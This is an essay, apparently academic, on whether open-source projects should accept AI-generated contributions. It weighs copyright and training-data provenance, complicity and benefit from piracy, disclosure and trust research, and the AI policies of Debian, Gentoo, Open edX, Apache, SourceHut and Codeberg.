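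Anyone who fully accepts the comparison between training a model and a person learning from books has less reason to prefer an ethically sourced model. If it is fine to learn from a lawfully obtained book without the author's permission, then it is also fine to train a conventional model on one, and the only remaining copyright complaints are about piracy and copied output. The comparison doesn't affect whether reviewers have time to read AI-generated patches.

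Thorsten Glaser takes the opposite view in *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025), which treats a model's output as derived from its training data and at most as free as the model. The proposal would also require developers to train only on legally obtained works and honour all their licences. Under the proposal, Debian could not accept work written with ChatGPT. Comma's output would have a much better chance, but might still fail because the model can't credit the writers of the CC BY texts it was trained on.

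When Glaser resubmitted the proposal in 2026, Ansgar's *Re* (2026) objected that it would exclude the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and every program that depends on them. That is a strong reason for Debian not to apply the rule to outside software, but it doesn't show that Glaser is wrong about derivation. A project could avoid most of the problem by applying the rule only to its own contributors' work, as Gentoo does with its ban.

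### Rules that favour hosted models

Some projects allow the big hosted services but exclude models that people run at home. Open edX, the software project behind many online courses, allows only tools from Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google, on the grounds that they have "a sufficient reputation for proper training" (sarina, *Open edX AI Contribution Policy*).

The contributor arunmozhi asked the Open edX project to approve open-weight models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Zeta families, many of which run on ordinary computers. Arunmozhi argued that nobody can prove which model wrote a piece of code, and that approving models was starting to feel like approving text editors. Axim Collaborative, which manages the project, replied that output from a model trained in violation of licences might create legal problems for everyone who uses Open edX. It promised to review the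 request, but someone was still asking for a decision later in the discussion.

Axim's concern is reasonable, but it doesn't support this list, because outsiders can't inspect the training data behind ChatGPT or Claude, while Comma's training data is public. The list may also allow some downloadable models. It includes "all models and versions" from Google and OpenAI, which on a literal reading covers Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

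*Adopt the Open edX AI policy?*, a discussion at OpenCraft, a company that contributes to the project, contains a better argument for the list of approved tools. A participant had heard that these tools come with guarantees in case someone sues over their output. Such a guarantee covers some of the cost of a lawsuit, which no free download does. But it doesn't make copied code lawful, and the contract determines whether it protects the project and its users as well as the paying customer.

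The list of approved models burdens contributors. OpenCraft's *AI Policy* applies it even to internal Open edX work that the company doesn't plan to contribute. In the same OpenCraft discussion, someone compared the rule to allowing travel only by helicopter, because the approved models are among the most expensive. Staff may still use a local model to summarise text or answer questions, but not for code contributions.

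In June 2025, developers of the Apache Cassandra database discussed refusing output from any model without a filter against reproducing its training data, unless the tool could ensure that the output's licence was compatible. The developer who raised the idea acknowledged that it would basically prohibit local models. Another objected that it would reject even a test that a local model wrote for a person's own code, where the copyright risk is very low.

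A filter addresses a real risk. One participant suggested, without a source, that local models copy protected code in fewer than one completion in 10,000. At exactly that rate, a contributor who accepted 2,000 completions would have an 18% chance of including at least one copy. But filtering doesn't require a hosted model, because someone who runs a model with published training data could search the data for each long passage before submitting it. Apache Cassandra's *AI-Assisted Contribution Policy*, a later draft, follows the general rules of the Apache Software Foundation, the charity behind Cassandra, and requires a human contributor to review and take ownership of the code.

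The Apache Software Foundation once refused to publish a list of approved tools, explaining in *Add FAQ section about approved tools* that telling developers what tools to use is not in its interest. But in August 2026 it drafted a list, *generative tooling terms reviewed*. The draft is not yet official guidance, and it covers only whether a tool's terms restrict what people may do with the output.

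This test is more favourable to self-hosting than Open edX's list, and specific versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS pass it, along with ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. But it doesn't consider training data. Under the draft, contributors shouldn't submit StarCoder's output without asking first, because its licence passes on restrictions and requires disclaimers on generated code. A contributor could therefore use ChatGPT freely but would need advice before using StarCoder, whose developers used only permissively licensed code and let programmers opt out. The draft also warns against Devstral 2, which Nussbaum had given as an example of a more open alternative, because its licence excludes anyone whose employer earns more than \$20 million a month. Comma and Apertus aren't in the draft, which means only that nobody has reviewed their terms.

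## Whether a difference that nobody can observe should matter

Suppose that three contributors send a project the same fix for a printer driver, character for character. One wrote the fix by hand. Another generated it at home with Comma, a model whose developers trained it only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The third also generated it at home, but with a model whose developer trained it on pirated books. The fix works, and a maintainer has reviewed each copy with equal care.

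One argument for treating the copies alike goes as follows:

1. Only its effects on the people it protects, the end users, can justify a rule about contributions.
2. Identical patches have identical effects on end users.
3. Nothing can therefore justify a rule that accepts one of these patches and refuses another.

The claim about identical effects is close to true. The printer works equally well whichever copy the maintainer merges. The person who typed the fix might be better able to repair it next year, but someone who used a model carefully could understand the code just as well. The example also leaves out the practical reasons for bans, most of which concern the effects of receiving many AI-generated patches.

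The conclusion is still hard to accept, because the same reasoning would excuse selling a stolen bicycle, since it rides exactly like one from a shop. Copyright law also distinguishes between identical texts by how they were written. Copying someone else's poem infringes copyright, but independently writing the same poem does not. The argument's mistake is therefore probably its premise that only effects on end users count.

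### Preferences about how people make things

People often care how a product was made even when the method leaves no trace in it. *Preferences for Processes* (Kysar, 2004) discusses preferences about working conditions, environmental damage and genetic modification. It quotes an example in which a slice of apple pie that you know was stolen is not the same thing to you as a similar slice that came as a gift.

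Kysar gives three explanations for such preferences. People may want to change how companies make things. They may get satisfaction from a market that connects their purchases with issues they care about. Or they may see a purchase as a moral act, whatever its effects. A user who avoids AI-written software could have any of these motives.

Facts about production matter most to people who want to change it. Someone who refuses a patch written by Comma because they think every AI developer uses pirated books is mistaken, and accurate information would correct them. Wanting to read words that a person chose doesn't depend on a mistake of this kind.

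Kysar points out that people's choices depend on what information they have, so we can't use those choices to decide what information they should get. A maintainer might answer that users have never complained about AI code, but if nobody told users that a model wrote part of a program, their silence is weak evidence that they wouldn't mind.

Some evidence suggests that people do mind, at least about art. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) cites research by Małecki and colleagues in which people appreciated artworks less when a label said AI had generated them, regardless of quality. This could be simple prejudice, or people may value knowing that a person made the work, which they couldn't learn by looking at it more closely.

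It is less clear whether a lie harms a reader who never discovers it. If only people's experiences matter, it doesn't. But people who want a faithful partner usually wouldn't be satisfied with a well-hidden affair. Preferences about how things are made seem similar, since hiding child labour from someone who objects to it doesn't give them what they want.

A preference alone doesn't justify a rule. Some users might want software written only by people of their own nationality, and a project should ignore that preference. People who want to ban AI-generated work need to explain why its origin matters, and they may have a stronger case for novels than for printer drivers.

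### Qualities that buyers can never check

Markets already deal with many qualities that buyers can't observe. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and colleagues, describes the usual classification, in which buyers can judge clothes by inspecting them before paying and wine by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after buying them. A car owner, for example, often can't tell whether a repair was necessary. The origin of a driver patch is also such a quality, since someone could use the driver for ten years without learning who or what wrote the patch.

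Such qualities have real economic effects. Suppose readers will pay \$10 for a novel if they know a person wrote it and \$4 if they know a model did. They can't tell the two apart, so they pay according to how far they trust the label. If a share $h$ of the novels labelled "human-written" really are, the price in dollars is

$$4+6h$$

Suppose human authors need \$8 a copy to keep writing. They get it only if at least two thirds of the labels are true. If only half are true, the price is \$7 and human authors start to stop writing. The share of true labels then falls further, and the price drops towards \$4. Readers who wanted human novels end up without them, although none of them could prove that any particular copy's label was false.

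Having some honest sellers may not prevent this. Streb and Torrens (2012) modelled such a case in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, where some people in a market dislike lying and so mean what they say. These people made trade more likely only if the market met a condition on traceability.

Supporters of labels for AI-generated work often have something like fair-trade coffee in mind. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, argues that labels would help readers who value "soul" find human writing and help readers who want AI-generated work find that. Fair-trade certifiers can visit farms and compare what a company bought with what it sold, but nobody visits contributors' homes to check which models they run.

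The comparison works better for the model than for the patch. An auditor can examine Comma's published training data roughly as a certifier examines a farm's accounts. But a label on the patch is accurate only if the contributor also used Comma, and the only evidence of that is usually the contributor's word.

Fair-trade labels don't always describe the physical product either. For cocoa and some other crops, a factory can mix certified and uncertified supplies, as long as it buys enough of the certified crop to match what it sells under the label. People who buy this chocolate support certified farmers, but may be eating cocoa from other farms. A project could similarly accept work from any model and ask contributors to pay into a fund for authors. That might satisfy people who mainly care about payment, but not those who think authors should be able to refuse the use of their writing, or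 those who want work written by a person.

A closer comparison is a vegetarian guest who asks whether the soup contains meat stock. The guest may be unable to taste it, and no inspector will visit the kitchen, but the guest still has a good reason to ask, and the host has a good reason to answer truthfully. The ingredients matter even though the answer is less certain without an inspection.

### Harm to the authors

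Many rules about production protect people other than the buyer. A US federal ban on shipping goods made by child labour across state lines was meant to protect the children, even though a shirt that a child sewed may be as good as any other. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1918, reasoning that the goods were "of themselves harmless", but overruled that decision in 1941.

International trade law has a similar dispute. Trade panels ruled against American restrictions on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins. Governments never formally adopted the panels' reports, but Howse and Regan explain that it became conventional wisdom that a country may not restrict a product because of how it was made, unless an exception applies. They doubted that this view would go unchallenged for long.

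For the patch from the model trained on pirated books, the people to consider are the books' authors. In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze (2024) argues that training on people's work without permission is theft of their labour. The paper is about image generators, but Goetze extends the conclusion to text and code tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot.

Goetze bases the charge of theft on John Locke's account of property, in which people own what they make because they own the labour that went into it. Goetze quotes an artist who compares training data to wheat. A baker who makes bread from stolen wheat has also done some work, but had no right to the wheat. Goetze rejects some other meanings of theft, because nobody has taken an original painting from its owner and models rarely reproduce a whole work.

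An obvious objection here too is that human artists study other people's work without asking. Goetze replies that artists have long shared work on the understanding that it will inspire other people, but they had no such understanding with companies that collect billions of images to build a model. Goetze concludes that this new use requires explicit consent, and that taking the work without it treats artists merely as a means.

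This reply depends on what people could reasonably expect, and expectations differ between fields. Programmers who release code under an open licence expect strangers to reuse it in ways they didn't foresee, but novelists usually don't expect this of their books. Search engines began copying web pages without asking each owner, and most owners came to accept it because the engines sent them visitors. The lack of an established norm is a good reason to ask first, but by itself it doesn't seem to show that every use made without asking is theft.

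Goetze also argues that models work so fast and on such a scale that they can crowd artists out of their own market, with most of the benefit going to large technology companies. Neither royalties nor a public-domain training set would solve this, although Goetze says that some image generators trained on permitted or public-domain material would avoid the ethical faults of those trained on scraped work.

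Lack of consent counts against the model trained on pirated books, but much less against Comma. Competition counts against both models if people use them to replace paid work, and perhaps against neither if a volunteer uses one to fix a printer driver that nobody would have paid to fix.

The harm can also reach readers. According to *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), some fan fiction writers have taken down public work to keep it away from AI developers. Everyone who might have read those stories loses the chance to, including people who have never used a language model.

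### Complicity in something already done

The developer, not the contributor, pirated the books used to train the model, and did so before the contributor downloaded it. Generating another patch takes nothing more from the books' authors. A defender of the contributor could therefore accept Goetze's whole argument and still say that only the developer did wrong.

Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes two common assumptions behind this defence: that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could control whether it happened. Together, these assumptions can leave nobody accountable for a harm that a large group causes. Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people are accountable for what they intentionally take part in, even if their own part made no difference.

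On this view, an engineer who helped collect the pirated books is still to blame even if a colleague would have done it anyway. The contributor's position is different because they shared no plan with the developer. Kutz separately discusses people who help with another person's wrong without intending to promote it. That case doesn't cover the contributor either, because nobody can help with a wrong that is already complete.

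Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), also tie complicity to contributing to the wrong. They consider how bad the wrong was, how much the person contributed, what the person knew and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The contributor added little to the wrong and shared little of the wrongdoer's purpose, even if they knew about the piracy.

A contributor who uses a model trained on pirated books is more plausibly complicit in the next act of piracy. The law punishes people who knowingly buy stolen goods partly because thieves steal what they expect to sell. Developers likewise train models because they expect people to use them. If such models are popular, developers have more reason to make another. But the contributor can reply that a single user won't change any developer's plans.

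### Whether one user makes a difference

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answers this kind of reply with an example about chickens. A butcher orders another crate of 25 whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group whose size makes each purchase decisive. If so, staying away would have spared 25 chickens. The expected effect of one purchase is

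$$\frac{1}{25}\times 25=1$$

chicken. It stays at one if the butcher orders in hundreds, because the chance falls as the crate gets bigger.

Suppose a developer trains a new model for every million downloads of the current one, and pirates 500,000 books each time. A single download has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the next model, so its expected effect is half a pirated book. The numbers are invented to illustrate how a tiny chance of a large effect can matter.

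The calculation works less well for someone who runs the model at home. A butcher notices when chickens leave the shelf, but a developer may see only how many people download the model, not what they do with it, so it learns no more from a user's thousandth patch than from the first. Kagan accepts that if a customer somehow knew a purchase would change nothing, nobody could object to it because of its consequences. Someone who already has the model on disk is close to that position. Self-hosting therefore removes much of the user's influence on the developer, along with much of the evidence of use.

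Disclosure could make the effect worse, because publicly crediting a particular model with a good patch advertises that model. The authors would be better off in this respect if the contributor said nothing, though that may wrong the maintainer.

Kagan also mentions that a purchase may encourage other people, and that this influence can be decisive. A well-known project that openly accepts such patches may influence many contributors and perhaps some developers. Concern about future piracy is therefore a better reason for a project to have a rule than for blaming one person for one patch.

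In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) rejects this way of calculating expected effects, partly because real suppliers may have so much slack that a single purchase has almost no chance of changing their decisions. Defenders of the calculation reply that a more complicated supply chain doesn't necessarily change the average effect. The dispute is partly factual, and there is hardly any evidence about how developers respond to downloads.

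Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, instead denies that an act must make a difference to help. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, illustrates the problem with a case from Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water they could pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man a single extra drop, which he wouldn't notice. Nefsky thinks adding a pint can still help, roughly because it's still possible that too few people will add theirs and the effort will fail.

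Nefsky imagines a machine that will fill the cart completely whatever anyone does. Adding a pint then no longer has the same point, because the outcome is settled. The piracy behind the existing model is also settled, but the training of the next model isn't, so the duty to help applies much more clearly to future authors than to past ones.

Nefsky doubts that taking part in a group is enough without a connection of this kind to the outcome. If adding a pint were useless, it would be hard to see why it counted as doing one's part. If the point were only to express concern, holding up a banner would do just as well. Likewise, a contributor who avoids the model only to show disapproval could publish a complaint and keep using the model.

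If Nefsky is right, the duty is also flexible. In the case of climate change, it requires people to choose often enough not to fly or drive, but it doesn't make each trip wrong. A programmer might similarly have a duty to usually avoid models trained on pirated books. A project would therefore need a further reason for a ban that covers every patch.

Other philosophers aren't convinced that an act can help without making a difference. Asker's *The problem of collective impact* (2023) argues that Nefsky's account fails by its own standards, and Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* also questions the account. For a contributor working offline with an old download, the no-difference reply remains fairly strong.

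### Benefiting from someone else's wrong

The contributor might owe the authors something even without having harmed them. Butt (2007) argues in *On Benefiting from Injustice* that people who gain from an injustice can have a duty to compensate its victims, even if they did nothing wrong and never asked for the benefit.

Butt discusses a case in which your neighbour pays a company to resurface their driveway, but the neighbour's enemy secretly changes the instructions and the workers resurface your driveway instead. Robert Fullinwider, who devised the example, thinks you owe the neighbour nothing because you never chose the benefit. In Butt's version, the work cost £500 but you would have paid only £200 for it. You then owe up to £200 if the enemy doesn't pay, since giving more would leave you worse off than if nothing had happened.

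Butt's reason is that condemning an injustice commits a person to helping undo its effects, and that refusing to help "undermines the condemnation." Someone who calls the act wrong but keeps everything they gained from it doesn't seem to take the condemnation seriously.

Someone who knowingly downloads a model trained on pirated books has less of an excuse than the owner of the driveway. Even Fullinwider accepts that people who knowingly and voluntarily benefit from a wrong may have to bear some of the cost.

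But the benefit from the pirated books may be small. Suppose the model saves the contributor three hours on the printer driver, and a model of the same size trained without those books would have saved two hours and fifty minutes. The contributor has gained ten minutes from the piracy. Pirated novels probably help very little with printer drivers, though pirated programming textbooks might help more.

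Butt's principle also supports compensation more clearly than it supports refusing the patch. The contributor could pay the authors and still submit the patch. If the developer had already compensated them fully, the contributor might owe nothing. And if the maintainers merged the patch, everyone with that printer would benefit slightly, so the duty could spread across millions of people who each owed a fraction of a penny.

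The principle remains controversial. Barry and Wiens (2014) argue that its supporters overlook cases where it is implausible that beneficiaries should have to pay. Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy* describes Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's broader challenge to the four best explanations of why innocent beneficiaries should give up their gains. Butt's later defence, *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, acknowledges that supporters need to explain which cases the principle covers. The principle gives the contributor a reason to pay something, but it is a weak basis for a ban.

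### What perfect forgeries suggest

In the arguments so far, a work's origin is separate from the work itself. The philosophy of forgery raises the possibility that origin is part of what a work is.

In 1937 a Dutch museum acquired *The Supper at Emmaus*, which experts had praised as a masterpiece by Johannes Vermeer. Han van Meegeren later confessed to painting it. Alfred Lessing, in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965), argued that the confession did not make the picture any less beautiful, but that the picture lacked originality. Vermeer had achieved something new in the seventeenth century, and van Meegeren could not repeat that achievement by painting in the same way in the twentieth.

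Nelson Goodman addressed a similar puzzle in *Languages of Art* (1968). He argued that even if you can't see any difference between an original and a forgery today, you may learn to see one, and knowing this gives you a reason to look at them differently now. Van Meegeren's forged Vermeers support his point, since they now strike many people as obviously modern.

This doesn't help with the three patches, because nobody will ever learn to see a difference between identical strings of characters. Goodman himself held that any correctly spelled copy of a novel is a genuine instance of the work, whereas even a perfect copy of a painting is not. By this test the three patches are the same text, whoever or whatever produced them.

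A contributor can still misrepresent how a text came about. Denis Dutton argued in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) that a work of art is the result of a performance, and that we admire it partly for what the artist did. If you admire a pianist's speed on a recording and then learn that an engineer sped up the tape, the recording sounds the same, but you were admiring something the pianist didn't do.

Dutton's view explains why the origin of a novel or memoir matters to many readers. They may care that a novelist found a way to describe grief, or that a memoirist lived through the events described. Readers can accept this view without claiming that AI-generated work can't be art. Goetze is wary of that claim because critics once dismissed photography in nearly the same terms.

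Russ Allbery's *Re* (2025), a long message to Debian's developers, distinguishes art from most software. Allbery considers art a deeply meaningful form of human communication and thinks people should get the artist's consent before making substantial use of it. But most software is functional, and Allbery doesn't think it morally justifiable to protect every program as strongly as a novel. Some programs are personal expression, though probably not most.

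The forgery comparison therefore fits novels and personal letters well, but device drivers poorly. Within a software project, it fits a thank-you message better than a configuration file. It also fits code that serves as evidence of skill, as in a programming contest or a job application, because the reader wants to know what the person can do.

However, a model trained on art can also write functional code. If its developer pirated novels to train it, the novelists have the same complaint whether the model writes a poem or a printer driver. Allbery's distinction weakens the claim that users need to know who wrote the driver, but it doesn't excuse the piracy.

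### Lying about the patch

A contributor can do wrong by lying about a model even if using the model was harmless. Goetze gives the example of a student who submits an AI-generated image for a digital painting assignment. This is plagiarism because the student takes credit for work they didn't do, and Goetze classes the wrong as deception rather than theft. If the assignment were to write a good prompt and touch up the result, the student could use the same model without deceiving anyone.

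The table separates the two questions for several ways of submitting the printer fix to a project that asks where contributions came from.

| What the contributor did | What the contributor said | Objection to how they got the patch | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed it | "I wrote it" | None | No |
| Paid another programmer for it | "I wrote it" | None | Yes |
| Used Comma | "Comma wrote it" | Weak, for most people | No |
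| Used Comma | "I wrote it" | Weak, for most people | Yes |
| Used the model trained on pirated books | "That model wrote it" | Depends on the arguments about authors | No |
| Used the model trained on pirated books | "I wrote it" | Depends on the arguments about authors | Yes |

Careful sourcing may resolve the authors' complaint, but someone who lies about using Comma still gives a false answer to the maintainer's question. That deceives the maintainer just as much as lying about the other model would.

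Silence is harder to judge. If a project has no rule on AI and nobody asks, a contributor who says nothing usually deceives nobody, just as people don't normally mention which text editor they used. But when a contributor knows that a project clearly bans AI, submitting a patch implies that the patch complies, so staying silent misleads the maintainer almost as effectively as a false statement. Customs matter too. A speechwriter who stays anonymous doesn't wrong the politician, because both agreed to it, but a maintainer who bans AI hasn't agreed to its undisclosed use.

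The lie affects what the maintainer gets to decide even if it is never discovered, so the contributor can't defend it by repeating the original argument that the maintainer will never find out. Maintainers choose which risks to accept and what kind of project to spend their time on, and a false answer takes part of that choice away from them. It also leaves a false record. If a court later ruled that output from the other model infringed copyright, the maintainers would want to find every patch it had written, and they would be likely to miss this one because their records would be wrong.

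A contributor may reasonably think that the ban is pointless or unfair, especially if they need a model because of an injury. That is a good reason to ask for an exception or argue for a different rule, but a much weaker reason to lie, because free-software licences usually let people publish their own modified version. The contributor can include the printer fix in that version, say which model wrote it, and let users decide whether to install it.

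## Whether to keep a rule that depends on honesty

When maintainers can't tell how a contributor made a patch, a ban on AI works only if contributors choose to obey it. In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on whether to adopt such a ban.

### Debian's vote

Voters ranked eight proposals and "None of the above". Debian (2026) counted 425 ballots from an electorate of 1,045 developers. The counting method first drops any proposal that too few voters preferred to "None of the above". It then compares the remaining options in pairs, and an option that beats all the others wins.

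| Proposal | Voters who preferred it to "None of the above" | Voters who preferred "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all AI-assisted contributions | 144 | 257 |
| Reject AI as far as practical, with compulsory disclosure | 176 | 230 |
| Forbid AI output but allow AI as a research aid | 213 | 192 |
| Discourage AI because of its effect on the climate | 225 | 176 |
| Allow AI and ask contributors to label its work | 259 | 146 |
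| Allow AI on conditions that include disclosure | 267 | 139 |
| Discourage AI, with voluntary disclosure | 276 | 133 |
| Neither endorse nor prohibit AI, with voluntary disclosure | 281 | 126 |

Matthias Geiger's ban would have amended the Social Contract, which sets out Debian's basic commitments, so it needed three votes in favour for each vote against, or 301 of the 401 voters who expressed a preference. It received 144, too few even for a simple majority.

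Marc Haber's proposal won, and voters preferred it to the ban by 287 to 115. Under it, AI-assisted work must meet the same standards as any other work, and contributors should understand, review and test what they submit. They are encouraged but not required to disclose AI use. The closest rival was Lucas Nussbaum's proposal, under which contributors should disclose substantial AI use. It lost to Haber's by 203 to 148. The two proposals also differ in other ways, so this result doesn't show that voters objected to disclosure rules. Nussbaum's proposal also narrowly beat another one that made disclosure voluntary.

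The proposals on Debian's ballot handle enforcement differently. Geiger concedes that the ban could be difficult to enforce but calls it "a statement of intent" and trusts Debian's community to follow it in good faith. Pierre-Elliott Bécue, whose proposal allows AI and asks for labels, calls bans "counter-productive and unenforceable". But the labels depend on honesty too, because a maintainer who can't detect AI use can't tell when a label is missing. Bécue also trusts contributors to judge when they need one. Holger Levsen's climate proposal only states a position, because Levsen accepts that AI use may be impossible to detect. Ian Jackson's proposal treats undisclosed use as a disciplinary offence.

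Doubts about enforcement probably don't fully explain the result. Gard Spreemann's proposal to forbid AI output would have been just as hard to enforce as Geiger's ban, yet a small majority preferred it to "None of the above". It lost to Haber's proposal by 251 to 139. Many voters could apparently accept a ban that relied on trust, but more wanted to allow AI.

### Bans without detectors

SourceHut, a code-hosting company, adopted a ban at about the same time. From 10 September 2026, its terms forbid original content written with a language model, including code, bug reports and emails. People may still ask a model questions or have it review their work privately, though SourceHut discourages this.

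SourceHut's staff will not run detectors or search for hidden AI use. They compare the rule to the company's financial aid, which users receive without proving that they need it. But if staff discover that someone lied about using AI, they will suspend the account. They will not punish AI use from before the rule, and they will act against users who harass people over it.

In July, Codeberg's members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, for a narrower rule that targets projects that are mostly AI-generated. The site's staff don't plan to spend much time on automatic scanning. They expect to tolerate small experiments, and a project with an active community or a long history from before language models is unlikely to have trouble. A project may no longer be welcome if it uses far more storage or computing time than its few developers could need for work done by hand.

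Staff can measure storage but not what share of a project a model wrote. In *Codeberg Divides*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) calls the rule vague and expects it to be hard to enforce. He could not say what percentage of some recent projects was AI-generated. He suggests that Codeberg either forbid AI completely or, if its real concern is spam and wasted resources, write rules about those. Rules about spam and resources would depend much less on honesty, but they wouldn't satisfy members who object to AI for other reasons.

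Gentoo's developers had discussed the same problem in 2024, in the thread Górny started. Sam James worried that the ban was "slightly performative" because it depended on honesty, but he didn't think this was a reason not to try. Górny replied that reliable detection was not feasible and that, even if it were, Gentoo shouldn't actively pursue everything that looked AI-generated. The purpose of the ban was to tell people that Gentoo did not want such contributions and to ask them politely not to send any.

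Matt Jolly objected that people who abuse AI would do so regardless of the rules, and that Gentoo already had ways to deal with bad contributions. Eli Schwartz answered that rules for people acting in good faith are useful even if others ignore them, because some contributors will stop sending poor AI output once they know it is unwelcome. Schwartz's answer is convincing for people who don't know what a project wants, but it applies less to experienced contributors who know the rule and disagree with it.

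### What an unenforceable rule can do

Many ordinary rules work without much checking. Most guests take off their shoes because their host asks them to, even if nobody checks. A project's rule can work the same way when contributors respect the people who made it.

Some evidence suggests that written AI policies affect behaviour. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which projects that adopted explicit policies also had more disclosure of AI use. The policies may have caused this, but projects that write policies may also attract more careful contributors.

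Support among members probably matters a lot. About 71% of the Codeberg members who voted for or against the rule backed it, so many users may feel bound by it. If Debian had adopted Geiger's ban, it would have relied on voluntary compliance from a group in which most voters preferred no decision.

A rule also gives moderators clear grounds to act when they do find a breach. Peter Böhm, a moderator of Gentoo's forum, recalled a chatbot that posted 76 times in one day. Böhm asked which rule allowed the moderators to ban it, and colleagues replied that chatbots usually failed the general requirements for posts. But Böhm realised that a chatbot whose posts made sense would meet those requirements, and so supported an explicit ban.

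Maintainers already impose penalties under their AI policies. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against poor AI-generated work in the policies they studied. Quickly closing pull requests (proposed changes) accounted for 48.4% of these, and banning or blocking users for 20.8%. Maintainers can often use these measures without proving that AI was involved, because the poor quality is visible.

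The threat of a penalty can deter people even when discovery is unlikely. Suppose a developer on SourceHut would save three hours by secretly using a model, but would need 200 hours to move their projects and rebuild their contacts after a suspension. On average, hiding the use would lose them more time than it saves if the chance of discovery is above 3/200, or 1.5%. Someone who opened an account yesterday has almost nothing to lose, so the threat hardly affects them. Penalties therefore work best on established members, who may also be the most likely to obey without them.

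### Who bears the cost

A ban mainly disadvantages the people who obey it. Suppose 100 contributors would like to use AI, and a ban persuades 70 of them not to. The project receives less AI-generated work, as intended. But those 70 now work more slowly than the 30 who ignore the ban, and the 30 may get more credit because they produce more. If some of the 70 need AI because of an injury, as Jolly did, the ban harms them much more.

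A ban can also harm people who never used AI. Codeberg's staff describe growing mistrust, in which people who worked hard to analyse a bug are accused of using a model. Others tell their models to avoid recognisable patterns, which makes reviewers more suspicious of everyone. SourceHut's decision not to look for hidden AI use should reduce false accusations by staff, though users may still accuse one another.

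Rich Freeman warned Gentoo's developers that if a project drives away the 10% of contributors who disagree with each position it takes, it will eventually have few people left. This is a good argument against adopting many such rules, but a weaker one against a single rule that most contributors care about.

A strict ban also deprives maintainers of information. If admitting to AI use means certain rejection, few people will admit it, and the project won't know which parts of its code came from which model. Partly for this reason, OSRF, a foundation that supports open-source robotics software, allows AI if contributors disclose it. In the discussion of that policy, someone asked whether honest users should face more scrutiny than those who hide their use. The reply was that contributors could now declare a model without being rejected for it, and that if a model turned out to reproduce protected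 code, the project could find and replace the affected contributions.

The Software Freedom Conservancy goes further and calls full disclosure a "moral imperative". Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* asks contributors to name the system and version and briefly explain how it helped, in a form that software can read from the project's history. The charity argues project leaders can't choose a sensible AI policy without knowing how much of their code involved AI.

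It also supports projects that refuse all AI-generated work, but asks them to treat someone who submits such work like a newcomer whose first patch isn't good enough, by thanking them and gently explaining why the project won't accept it. This matters because a contributor who expects public criticism has a strong reason not to disclose using AI.

### Whether admitting AI use costs trust

People who disclose AI use may lose trust even where no rule forbids it. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants trusted people less after learning that they had used AI. The effect was slightly weaker among participants with a positive attitude to technology.

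Trust fell furthest when someone used AI quietly and another person exposed it. Schilke and Reimann conclude that being open may be the better policy after all. But this depends on how likely exposure is. If disclosure costs a contributor an amount of trust $D$, exposure costs $X$, and the chance of exposure is $p$, then hiding AI use costs less on average when

$$p<\frac{D}{X}$$

If being caught hiding AI use damages a contributor's reputation three times as much as disclosing it, hiding it does less damage on average whenever the chance of being caught is below one in three. For a short patch from a self-hosted model, the chance is probably far lower. A contributor who cares only about their reputation therefore has a reason to stay silent, and maintainers have to hope that most contributors also care about being honest.

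*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a later paper by Schilke and Reimann, examines why disclosure reduces trust. Participants in an experiment who were told that someone had used AI saw that person's way of working as less typical, and then saw the person as less committed to the work and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann warn that this loss of trust can encourage people to hide their AI use and can penalize those who follow disclosure rules, even when their work is equally good.

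Most of these experiments weren't about programmers, and the evidence on code is mixed. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the accompanying message said the author had used AI, and whether the author was presented as junior or senior. The AI label had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, but they rated identical code lower when they thought a junior engineer had written it.

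Almost 98% of these engineers themselves used AI to write code. This fits an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, which Butler and colleagues summarise. In that study, reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but reviewers who had adopted AI themselves showed almost no such bias. One weakness of the Microsoft result is that the researchers didn't check whether each participant had noticed the label. We can also infer little from it about a volunteer project whose members have just voted to ban AI.

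Labels can change some decisions regardless of the code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 125 people, mostly master's students, two possible fixes for each of four security flaws. Models had written every fix, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a person had written one of the two, and let them change their minds. Most participants ignored the label, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted that the label was their reason.

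Reviewers may also have good reasons to treat AI-generated code differently. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). About 65% said they initially trusted AI-generated changes less, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-generated change, compared with 19% for a human one. These answers are self-reported, and the paper also cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which a human or AI label had no clear effect on whether 385 developers accepted a change.

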